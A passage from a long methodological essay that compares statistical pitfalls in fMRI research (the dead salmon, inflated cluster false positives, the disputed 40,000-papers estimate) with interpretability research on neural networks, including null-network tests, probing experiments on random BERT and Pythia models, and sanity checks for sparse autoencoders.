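Nichols started with the 42,158 papers found by a PubMed search and rounded that number down. The next two proportions came from Carp's survey, in which 241 of 300 papers had original data and 59% of those reported a correction. The last two came from a survey by Woo and colleagues, who found cluster inference in 607 of 814 papers, or 79% after Nichols removed the 6% with no correction. Among the 480 with enough detail, 115 used a threshold of 0.01 or looser. Nearly half of those 115 used FSL, where 0.01 was the default.

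Nichols had expected a higher total, but hadn't realised how many papers used no correction at all. Those papers didn't count towards it because they had no corrected significances to inflate. By the same method, there were about 13,000 of them (32,000 × 0.41). Some may have tested only a few regions chosen in advance, which needs little or no correction. The rest made the mistake that the salmon study illustrated, and their error rates were probably higher than those in the headlines.

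The estimate of 3,600 covers only the papers with the most inflated error rates. About 11,300 more used cluster inference with a stricter threshold, where the inflation was usually much smaller. Nichols defended the original sentence partly by arguing that cluster inference was the dominant method, which suggested that most of the literature was affected. The estimate doesn't quite support this, since the two groups total 14,900 papers, about 47% of those with original data, and most of the 14,900 had only the milder problem.

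In 2018, the team repeated the calculation with a narrower search that required the word "brain" and human subjects, and left out systematic reviews. It found 22,629 papers, which they rounded to 23,000:

23,000 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 2,570

They described this as about 2,500 papers, or just over 10%. The new total is lower only because the search was narrower, so it is not new evidence about how researchers analyse their data. The team also did not adjust for the proportion of papers with original data. Doing so would reduce the total to about 2,060, unless the narrower search had already removed the papers without original data.

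More seriously, the calculation mixes two surveys that disagree. Carp found a correction in 59% of papers, and Woo's group found one in 94%. If Nichols had used 94%, the first estimate would have been about 5,700 papers with the loose threshold and only 1,900 with no correction. Neither sample represents the whole literature. Carp drew only on papers with free full text in one database, while Woo's group searched seven leading journals for papers that mentioned a threshold. Both covered a few years around 2010, and Nichols applied their results to papers going back to the early 1990s. Some of the papers may have used permutation tests, which don't have the same problem, though Nichols thought this was rare.

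Eklund and colleagues thought that Yeung's survey of papers from 2017 supported their proportions, because 70% of the papers used cluster inference and 27% of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser. But multiplying these figures gives 19% of all the papers in the survey, well above the 11% that the team's own proportions imply. Most of the gap exists because nearly all the papers in Yeung's survey used some correction. Roughly a tenth to a fifth of fMRI studies used the worst setting. Nichols called the original calculation "rough-and-ready", but it is accurate enough to rule out the figure of 40,000 studies.

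### Judging a single paper

Readers usually want to know whether to believe one particular paper, and they can't judge that from an estimate for the whole literature. Eklund and colleagues suggest considering four possible states of an affected study. For example, a study might have used the loose threshold and found that anxious people respond more strongly than calm people in some region.

In a robust true positive, the difference is real and stays significant under a better method. In a fragile true positive, it is real but loses its significance, perhaps because the study was too small. In a false positive, there is no difference in the population that the researchers sampled. In an idiosyncratic false positive, there is also no difference in that population, but later studies find one in others. For example, the difference might not exist among the university students scanned in the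 original study, but later researchers might find it in patients with an anxiety disorder.

Reanalysing the data can't fully distinguish these states. If the result loses its significance, it could be a fragile true positive or a false positive, and telling which requires new data. If it remains significant, it is more likely to be real, but even a sound test produces some false positives. The idiosyncratic case also shows why a later success doesn't always mean the original evidence was sound.

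Nobody can redo the analysis in most cases, because the researchers didn't share their data. Alzforum's *Software Flaw Casts Doubt on Past Task fMRI Studies* adds that many papers don't specify which statistical method they used. Nichols told the news site STAT that only some of the 3,500 papers would be wrong, and that researchers would have to examine them one by one to find out which (Scientific American republished the article as *After Another Statistical Speed Bump*).

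Without the data, readers have to rely on what the paper reports. Eklund and colleagues recommend being most sceptical of uncorrected results, and very sceptical of clusters found with the 0.01 threshold whose corrected p-values are just under 0.05. They think large clusters with p-values far below 0.05 could remain significant if reanalysed.

It is hard to say how small a corrected p-value must be for a cluster to be trusted. Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada (2017), in *Reevaluating "cluster failure" in fMRI*, took task data that Eklund's team had analysed and checked which significant clusters also passed a permutation-based test that held the false discovery rate at 5%. At a cluster-defining threshold of 0.001, nearly all of them passed. At 0.01, only clusters with corrected p-values below 0.00001 passed reliably, so even a corrected p-value of 0.001 may not be safe with the looser threshold.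 Eklund and colleagues replied that the cut-off probably depends on the software, the smoothing, the type of scan and the number of people, so 0.00001 is a useful warning but not a general rule.

Mark Jenkinson, the main developer of FSL, told Alzforum that readers can still trust a result that others have replicated with independent data. This is mostly right, since random noise is unlikely to produce a false cluster in the same place twice. But the false clusters in the resting scans tended to recur in certain places, so a replication there with the same flawed method is less convincing than one elsewhere.

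Nichols also recommended combining studies in meta-analyses and publishing the full statistical map for every study so that others can apply a new threshold. Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist at Stanford, told STAT that a database of more than 10,000 fMRI papers could be used to predict fairly accurately from a scan whether someone was experiencing pain, happiness or fond memories. Such predictions would be impossible if the whole literature were noise, but they don't show that any particular paper in the database is right.

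### What became of the old figure

Specialists soon adopted the lower estimates. Brown and Behrmann gave the figure as 3,500 in 2017 and complained that the overstatement and the press coverage had cast doubt on fMRI itself. A 2018 article in Discover, *"Cluster Failure": fMRI False Positives Revisited*, explained that the 40,000 had referred to the whole literature and estimated that about 10% of it was at high risk.

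The old number now appears mainly in news stories from 2016. Mental Floss still uses the headline *Software Flaws May Invalidate 40,000 Neuroscience Studies*. Pelphrey's article, which its publisher now labels as more than five years old, still contains the 40,000 figure and the misreading of the 70%. *PNAS* changed the online version of the paper, so anyone who follows a link to it from one of these stories will no longer find the sentence that prompted the story.

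### Who the critics were

Bennett and his colleagues, who scanned the salmon, were brain-imaging researchers criticising a habit in their own field. They needed a scanner for the demonstration, but the argument requires only the arithmetic of multiple tests. Their knowledge of the field helped them see how many researchers were still ignoring that arithmetic.

Vul and colleagues, who were psychologists, drew their central point about selection from general statistics. The theory of psychological testing led them to suspect that the correlations were too high. They did not know how researchers had chosen their voxels, so they had to ask the research teams. Imaging specialists, including Nichols, then corrected some of the psychologists' broader claims.

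The cluster study needed far more technical knowledge. According to Miller (2016), in *Brain scans are prone to false positives, study says*, Eklund is an electrical engineer. He worked with Knutsson in a department of biomedical engineering. Nichols is a statistician who said he had compared methods for analysing brain images for "essentially my entire career". Counting false positives in resting scans takes computing power and little theory, but to explain them the team had to understand random field theory, the spatial structure of scanner noise and the code of three software packages.

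Determining how many papers had used a loose threshold required a survey of the literature, which that expertise could not replace. Nichols, who admitted he was no bibliometrician, tried to estimate the number only after the headlines had appeared.

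## Which features of brain imaging carry over to neural networks

The three critiques are about brain scans. Researchers who cite them as warnings about neural networks need a further argument, and the usual one is an analogy with three premises:

1. Brain-imaging analysts and interpretability researchers both test very large numbers of internal parts.
2. Neither group has an agreed right answer to check its results against.
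3. Both work in fields that reward striking pictures.

These conditions helped errors spread in brain imaging, so similar errors are likely in interpretability. But the analogy can only suggest which errors to look for, not how often they occur.

### How well the premises hold

A neural network can have even more parts to test than a brain scan. The GPT-4 dictionary alone had 16 million features, while a brain scan has about 100,000 voxels. But researchers can add sentences much more easily than they can recruit people. In the grid from the untrained copy of BERT, which used 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 was enough to reach p < 0.05. With 30,000 sentences, 0.011 would be enough. About 5% of unrelated parts would still pass by chance, but a correlation of 0.011 is too small to be mistaken for an important one.

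So much data creates the opposite problem, making even trivial relationships statistically significant. If favourable reviews are slightly longer than unfavourable ones, a unit that responds to length will correlate with sentiment. A tiny p-value then shows only that the correlation isn't exactly zero.

The second premise is mostly true as well. Nobody has a list of the steps a large trained network follows. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) points out that different methods for finding the important parts of an input give very different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. But interpretability researchers can test an explanation by altering the network and checking whether it behaves as predicted, which is rarely possible with a human brain.

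There is less evidence for the third premise. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) warns that complex systems are "easy to find stories in" and that a wrong explanation can be as satisfying as a right one. Bordt and colleagues cite work that compares some practices in the field to p-hacking, or trying analyses until one is significant. These sources make the premise plausible, but they don't measure how much either field rewards a good picture.

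### What full access changes

Neural networks are much easier to study than brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by an interpretability researcher, lists the advantages. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise, read every connection weight, and switch off or edit any part. They can also all study the same network. For example, the author and collaborators all know unit 447 in layer 4c of the image classifier InceptionV1 as a car detector.

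Some problems in brain imaging do not arise in neural networks. A unit in a fixed network gives the same activation whenever it receives the same input, so its reliability is 1, whereas Vul and colleagues assumed 0.7 for fMRI. Researchers can also rerun a published experiment on new inputs, while the data behind most of the doubtful cluster results in fMRI are unavailable. They can build a null network by randomising the weights, which removes anything the network learned. Eklund and colleagues had to use scans of resting people, whose brains were still active, as null data.

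Cluster tests have no close counterpart in neural networks, because the units in a layer usually have no natural neighbours. The general lesson about checking a method's assumptions still applies.

Picking the best of many attention heads and scoring it on the prompts used to pick it still exaggerates its effect, even though every activation was recorded exactly. Experiments on networks are also quick to run, so researchers can easily try many analyses, which raises the chance of a false positive just as testing more voxels does.

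Brain-imaging analysts have many choices to make, and different groups have reached different conclusions from the same data. But most analysts start from the same voxel-by-voxel model. Interpretability researchers have no such standard, so they choose among probes, saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuits, and then choose the settings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting these choices, but acknowledges that this doesn't stop researchers from making choices that favour their preferred explanation.

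### The microprocessor

A simulated computer chip offers the same full access as a neural network, and engineers already know how it works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested common neuroscience methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor processor used in early home computers. The simulated chip ran three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), which the study treated as the chip's behaviours.

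First they imitated a lesion study, in which researchers look at what an animal or person can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. They jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. This stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors and had no effect for 1,565. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

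Transistors carry out small steps in operations such as addition, and none of them is specialised for a game. Yet some of those 186 would count as "Donkey Kong transistors" by the usual logic of lesion studies.

The other methods had similar problems:

- Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Jonas and Kording displayed five of them, and knew that none was directly involved in setting the brightness.
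- A test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which store small amounts of data, affect the accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
- A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors as a few patterns found some that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. The matches were real but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

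Even in this sceptical study, the researchers had some freedom to choose what looked good. They used six patterns because that number gave "the most interpretable results", and they showed particularly interpretable matches.

Most of these findings were real effects, unlike the salmon's active voxels, which were false positives. Jamming one of the 186 transistors does stop just one game, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the transistor's function is to run that game. Neither exact recordings nor a correction for multiple comparisons would prevent this mistake. The study's main lesson for interpretability is that ablation can lead to the same mistake in neural networks.

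Jonas and Kording's chip study is weaker evidence against a longer investigation. They applied the methods in what they call a naive way, judged informally whether the results amounted to understanding, and examined only three games. They thought the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers often do isolate a narrow task, as Wang and colleagues did with sentences about John and Mary, and then run follow-up experiments.

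### Trying the tools on artificial networks

Lindsay proposes testing neuroscience methods on artificial neural networks, which are more like brains than a microprocessor is. Each test would have one of four outcomes: no interpretable result, a result that offers some intuition but suggests no experiment, a result that suggests an experiment, or a result that an experiment confirms.

Researchers could train a network to recognise handwritten digits with different kinds of visual noise added, then use a method that separates activity related to the digit from activity related to the noise. If the method separates them correctly, removing the noise-related activity should make the network better at recognising digits.

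Nobody knows in advance how such a network works, and Lindsay considers this an advantage because researchers who know the answer may steer the analysis towards it. That concern is reasonable, but a successful prediction doesn't prove an explanation right, since a different mechanism might predict the same result. Researchers still need tests on systems with known workings to catch methods that give convincing wrong answers.

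*Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026), a review of how brains combine the senses, also describes using artificial networks to check whether experimental tools give meaningful insights.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used a simulated zebrafish whose neural connections were known. The researchers recorded 36 units in its brain while it watched moving patterns, and a language model wrote and refined programs to predict the activity. The best programs were very accurate on the kinds of pattern used to develop them, but they failed on a new kind, and their connections didn't match those in the simulated brain. When the researchers supplied a wiring diagram showing which connections existed, the method recovered the strength of each connection and whether it excited or inhibited its target.

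They also ran the true circuit without its visual input. It predicted activity less accurately than a simple average of past activity did, so ranking models by accuracy would have rejected the correct mechanism. An interpretability researcher who ranks explanations by how well they predict activations could make the same mistake.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It tested a way of comparing neural activity between individuals, partly on a simulated population of networks. The method predicted activity accurately and also distinguished well between different mechanisms.

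*Transformer Connectomics* (2026) applied brain-imaging measures of connectivity to attention heads and recovered circuits that researchers had already found by other methods. This is useful evidence, but those circuits are themselves interpretability claims, so they are a less reliable check on the method than a chip's wiring would be. The paper presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses for later causal tests, which is about as much as this evidence supports.

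### The unit of sampling

A p-value describes what would happen if researchers repeated a study many times and there were no real effect. In a typical group fMRI study, each repetition would use new people. In a study of neural networks, each repetition could use new inputs, newly trained copies of the network, or different models, and the p-value means something different in each case.

Suppose a unit's activation correlates with sentiment across 300 randomly chosen film reviews, with p = 0.001. The sampling unit is the review, so the result is good evidence that the correlation would appear in other reviews of the same kind in this network. The test is like the first level of an fMRI analysis, which concerns a single person. Adding reviews would make the estimate more precise but would not show whether the correlation holds in other networks.

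Researchers can sometimes test a neural network on every possible input instead of a sample. For example, a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has only 10,000 possible inputs. A correlation computed across all of them is exact, so researchers don't need a p-value to generalise to other inputs.

To make a claim about networks trained in a certain way, researchers have to train several. Each training run has a random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and often the order of its training data. Suppose a researcher trains ten networks with different seeds and predicts that a certain type of head will respond more to favourable reviews. If nine networks show this, the arithmetic is the same as for the ten people reading words, and p is about 0.011. Running more reviews through each network would measure its effect more precisely, but the sample size would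 still be ten.

Corresponding parts of two networks can be hard to identify. fMRI software warps each brain onto a standard template, but as Trott (2025) explains in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 3 in one network may do the same job as head 7 in another. Researchers therefore need to match heads by something other than position, such as what they do or when they form during training.

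Trott tried this with heads that attend to the previous word or piece of a word. The study used Pythia, a family of language models released for research, with nine seeds at each of four sizes. In all four sizes, these heads tended to form after about 1,000 training steps. Their location varied much more. In the smallest models, for example, they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. A claim about when these heads form would therefore generalise better than one about where they are. (Trott measured only where the heads attend, and didn't test what they contribute to the model's predictions.)

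Claims about language models in general are even harder to support. Trott notes that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because developers built them for particular research or commercial purposes. Many also have similar designs and training data, so ten models may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. Listing the models in which a finding holds is usually clearer than calculating a p-value across them.

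Many interpretability papers study only one model. This is fine if the claim is only about that model, as it may be when a company studies the system it sells. Generalising from one network to others has the same problem as drawing conclusions about people from a single volunteer.

Adapting a brain test to a language model can also change the sampling unit. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) examines a test of whether people's responses to faint sounds vary smoothly or fall into two distinct states. A person's response to the same sound varies from trial to trial, but a fixed language model's internal response to the same text doesn't. The adapted test therefore uses texts that give clues about various concepts, and the sampling unit becomes the concept.

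The original test's model of smooth variation assumes one threshold for all items, but some concepts take more clues to recognise than others. With a given number of clues, some concepts will be above their threshold and others below it, which can look like two states even if each response varies smoothly. In simulated data with only smooth variation, the original test wrongly found two states in 989 of 12,000 datasets. Where the thresholds differed most, it made this error in 651 of 1,000.

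van Rooyen's adapted version made no such errors in the same 12,000 datasets, and detected two states in 599 of 600 datasets that had them, though these were easy cases. Its uncertainty intervals were still too narrow in six of the 12 smooth settings. The simulations measure how well the test works and are not evidence about any actual language model.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the problems with interpretability into four failure modes. It treats an explanation *e* as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be without a certain unit. The explanation's score is its average error over a chosen set of questions:

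*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(the network's answer, the explanation's answer)

Here *D* measures how far apart the two answers are, and a lower *L* is better.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Limited data, arbitrary settings or a missing correction lead to the wrong result | Coloured cells in the grid from untrained BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a high *L* | Looking for a single unit that represents a concept spread over many |
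| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations share the lowest *L* | Two different circuits account for a behaviour equally well |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A probe can read sentiment, so the researcher concludes that the network computes it |

The salmon's active voxels are an estimation error, since the paper counts missing corrections for multiple comparisons as estimation errors. It doesn't classify the other two brain-imaging errors, but they also fit best in this category. An inflated correlation is a poor estimate of the true one, and measuring the same voxels in new people would correct it. It could also be called a mismatch, because the correlation in the selected data differs from the one in the population, but by that standard almost any biased estimate would be a mismatch.

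The cluster tests produced estimation errors because they used the wrong null distribution. Statisticians would call the software's model of noise misspecified, but the paper uses "misspecified" for explanations that fit the network badly. Some related mistakes are clearer cases of mismatch. The signal from a vein in the Oulu scans was real and consistent, but it wasn't a response to a task. The claim about 40,000 studies used the size of a literature as a measure of how much of it was in doubt. Calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" is also a mismatch, because a transistor can be necessary for a game without being specialised for it.

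*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem, but none of the three critiques is mainly about it. The nearest parallel in brain imaging is reverse inference, in which a researcher infers a particular mental process from activity in a region that is involved in several. Corrections for multiple comparisons, independent data and better null distributions help with estimation error, but they can't show which of two explanations is right when both answer every question in the chosen set equally well. Researchers would need to ask a question that the explanations answer differently, or have good reason to rule one of them out.

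## Explanations found in networks that have learned nothing

A correction for multiple comparisons would probably clear the coloured cells from the grid for the untrained copy of BERT, but it wouldn't remove a second result that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports for the same network. A simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews from the network's activations better than guessing, even for sentences the probe wasn't trained on.

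Unlike the dead salmon, a random network responds to its input, because different sentences produce different activations. Testing more sentences would only make the probe's success more certain. The claim that the network learned about sentiment would still be in doubt, and researchers can check it by running the same probe on networks that have learned nothing.

### The null-network test

The researcher first runs the full method on the network of interest and records a score. For a probe, this could be its accuracy. For a circuit, it could be how closely the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour. The researcher then makes *B* null networks, which have the same architecture but can't contain the claimed mechanism, usually because their weights are random. The full method runs again on each one, with a new probe or a new circuit search every time. The p-value is

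*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

Suppose a researcher makes 20 null networks, and two of them score at least as high as the real network. Then *p* = 3/21, or about 0.14. If none score that high, *p* takes its smallest possible value, 1/(*B* + 1), where *B* is the number of null networks. This minimum is about 0.048 for 20 null networks and 0.0099 for 100.

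The added 1s count the real network as a member of the set. If the real network is no different from the null networks, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the *B* + 1 scores, so *p* is 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of null networks, but with fewer than 19, *p* cannot be as low as 0.05.

A researcher who tests all 12 of BERT's layers faces the multiple-comparisons problem again. A Bonferroni correction would require *p* ≤ 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null networks. Using each null network's highest score across the layers, as fMRI permutation tests do across voxels, would require only 19.

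*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that no dead-salmon results can remain when the null networks are fully random. This is slightly too strong, because a test with a 5% threshold can still pass as many as one random network in 20.

### Saliency maps that barely changed

Null networks became well known in interpretability through a 2018 test of saliency maps by Adebayo and colleagues. They randomised the weights of trained image classifiers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and recalculated the maps at each stage. A map that shows what the network learned should change as the learning disappears. Some maps did, including those based on plain gradients, but maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation barely changed. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without any training.

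These maps looked convincing because they highlighted the outline of the fish, where a person would expect a fish detector to respond. The test showed that a map's appearance is poor evidence about the network.

Binder and colleagues argued in 2023 that because the test randomises layers from the output backwards, the early layers stay intact for most of it. Parts of the image that strongly activate those layers will probably still have a large effect on the output, even after the later layers are randomised, so an accurate map should stay partly the same. They also showed that uninformative, noise-like maps can do very well on the test, because they differ completely from one network to the next. The test can expose a method that mostly ignores what the network learned, but it is a bad way to rank the methods that pass.

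### Three probing experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the formula to three probing tasks, with 100 null networks for each.

In the first task, the researchers trained a linear probe on each layer of the trained BERT to tell favourable sentences in film reviews from unfavourable ones, using activations averaged over each sentence. They used tenfold cross-validation, splitting 1,000 sentences into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and rotating until each part had been the test set. They then repeated this on copies of BERT with random weights.

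The probe did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but it was not significantly better than the probes on random networks at any layer. With a threshold of 0.05, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well or better at each layer. The probe's accuracy on these 1,000 sentences is therefore not good evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment. The result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about it, though, because the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

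In the second task, the probe had to label the part of speech, such as noun or verb, of each word in 500 sentences from a standard collection of news text. A conventional analysis would compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. The trained network's advantage was much smaller when it was compared with random networks instead, and only its middle layers were significantly better. The probe was also most accurate on those layers, as earlier studies had found.

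The third task repeats part of a well-known study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who looked for a "world model" inside language models. The probe was trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. The score was *R*², the share of variation explained.

In this task the null networks kept some of what the model had learned. A language model first converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called its embedding, which is learned during training. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers that process them.

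The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, which is plausible because many names and parts of names are typical of a region. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced *R*² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers scored slightly higher than the random ones, and at the last layer the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks' scores.

That is overwhelming evidence that the trained layers add something, but it doesn't show that they add much, because the random networks' scores were so close together that even a small improvement fell far outside their range. Much of the apparent map of the world was already in the embeddings, and if the trained network had been compared only with guessing, all of it would have been attributed to the layers.

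### Why a random network can score so well

A random layer scrambles its input but destroys surprisingly little of it. Suppose a probe can read a property from an embedding *x* by computing a weighted sum, *w* · *x*. A simple random layer multiplies *x* by a square matrix *W* of random numbers. Such a matrix almost always has an inverse, so

*w* · *x* = (*wW*⁻¹) · (*Wx*)

A probe with the weights *wW*⁻¹ would therefore give exactly the same outputs on the scrambled activations. Real layers also apply functions that lose some information. But in a language model like BERT or Pythia, each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing the input, so much of the original embedding remains after the last layer.

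A probe can detect sentiment in a random BERT because the network's output still depends on which words a sentence contains. Even if the embeddings are random too, the word "dull" gets the same embedding every time it appears. The average over a sentence therefore carries some information about whether "dull" is in it, and a probe can learn that the word usually means an unfavourable review. Similarly, a probe that can recognise "the" can label its part of speech, because "the" is always a determiner. For a word like "run", which can be a noun or a verb, the network has to use the context.

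In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of a larger model, Pythia-1B, to classify texts, for example by language or news topic. The probes were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the model before training. Guessing is about 50% accurate on such tasks, so the untrained model gave about three-quarters of the trained model's gain over guessing.

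A probe that scores high on a random network can still be useful, because it detects information that is present in the activations. A researcher who only wants to know whether the information is there can use the probe as it is. But if the claim is that the network learned or computes the property, the relevant number is how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the random ones.

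The improvement over a random network can be small even when the trained network depends heavily on a piece of information, because that information may already have been in the input. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to intervene on it, for example by ablation.

The improvement is also hard to measure on an easy task, because random networks already score close to the maximum. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests adding a task that a linear probe can't solve from the tokens alone. An example might be distinguishing "Ann is taller than Bob" from "Bob is taller than Ann", which contain the same words.

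### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders should be harder to fool, since they are supposed to find the network's own concepts instead of a property that the researcher chose. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.)

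They compared the trained model with three random versions:

- the model as it was before training, known as step 0
- the trained model with every set of weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place

They also included a control that was meant to fail. It used the trained model but replaced the embeddings with fresh random noise each time a token appeared, so two uses of the same word gave the model unrelated inputs.

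To score 100 features from each autoencoder, they had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a description of each feature. The model was then given new examples with certain tokens marked, and used the description to classify whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

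In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also often similar for the two versions. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. The basic pattern held for several autoencoder sizes. It also held with ten times as much training data for the 70-million and 410-million-parameter models.

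Examples of the features help explain the scores. One feature from a fully random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described it as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. The description sounds plausible, but the network had no concept of authority and the feature was just detecting a token. Another feature, from the step-0 model, responded to "trainers" whether the word meant people, shoes or medical simulators.

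Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy. If a feature's activation is divided among tokens in shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2. Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

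The average score hid this difference because a feature that detects one token is very easy to describe. Researchers need both the score and entropy, since the noise control had high entropy throughout even though its features meant nothing.

It is less clear why random networks yield such tidy features. Language is already sparse, because any given sentence leaves out most words and topics, and random layers may preserve this sparsity. Suppose *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of mostly zero concept strengths and *D* packs them into fewer numbers. A random layer *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which is the same sparse list packed differently. But Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks made their outputs sparser even when the input was noise, so the architecture may create some of the structure. They didn't determine which effect matters more.

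### The case for autoencoders

Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may find things in trained models that they don't find in random ones. They object only to treating a high average score as proof. They also mention two studies that found clearer differences between trained and random models. In one, description scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In the other, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in models trained on chess games than in random models.

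Others have defended autoencoders more directly. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Karvonen, Samuel Marks and other researchers replied on Twitter that the results were valid but partly due to how Heap and colleagues had scored the descriptions.

Karvonen and colleagues then ran their own comparison. They trained autoencoders with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, before and after the model itself was trained, and applied several of their tests. The autoencoders from the trained model did significantly better on most of the tests, including sparse probing, which checks whether a few features are enough to identify a concept. On that test, the autoencoders from the untrained model did about as well as a probe that reads the raw activations directly, or worse, which suggests that they had found nothing abstract.

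On automated descriptions, however, the trained model's autoencoders were only slightly ahead. Karvonen and colleagues had the language model pick out whole passages instead of marked tokens, and suggested that this might explain why their results differed from Heap's. But Heap and colleagues had also tried a test on whole passages and found similar scores for trained and random models. The scoring method may explain some of the disagreement, but the main finding doesn't depend on it.

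Autoencoders from the untrained model unexpectedly scored higher than those from the trained model on one test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP). TPP switches off the features most related to one category, such as dentists, and checks whether this harms a probe for that category without harming the others. Karvonen and colleagues warned against reading much into this result, because probes on the untrained model start from a lower accuracy, so the scores aren't comparable.

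*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the TPP test itself. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, saved copies of autoencoders as they trained on a single language model and tested each copy. When the test switched off 500 features, TPP scores fell as training went on. Different starting accuracies can't explain the drop, because the language model never changed.

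The same audit also weakens part of the defence. Karvonen and colleagues had named sparse probing and spurious correlation removal (SCR) as the tests that most clearly favoured the trained model. SCR checks whether switching off a few features can stop a classifier from, say, using gender to guess someone's profession. Chanin found that SCR scores could also fall during training, and recommends using neither SCR nor TPP to evaluate autoencoders. Sparse probing held up better, so it is the strongest evidence that autoencoders pick up something from a trained model that an untrained one lacks.

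### Randomising the autoencoder instead

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised part of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged, to test whether good scores show that the autoencoder learned meaningful features. The autoencoder's first layer (the encoder) determines when each feature is active. Its second layer (the decoder) gives each feature a direction, which is the pattern the feature adds to the rebuilt activations.

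They compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds. One had its decoder frozen at random values, and another had its encoder frozen at random values. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder's directions could move a limited distance from their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders matched the fully trained ones on automated descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Causal editing tests whether changing some features can make a model answer, for example, that Paris is in Japan while still answering that people there speak French.

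No single restricted autoencoder achieved all of these scores. The figures below are for one popular design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
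| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline uses the best restricted score in each column. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but is much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across all the models and layers tested, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. If full training made no difference, about three of those 60 comparisons would be significant by chance.

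Some of these autoencoders are also only partly random. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when to activate each feature, and sparse probing and automated descriptions both depend on when features are active. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter null for these two tests. It did noticeably worse on probing, and only about 30% of its features had description scores above 0.7.

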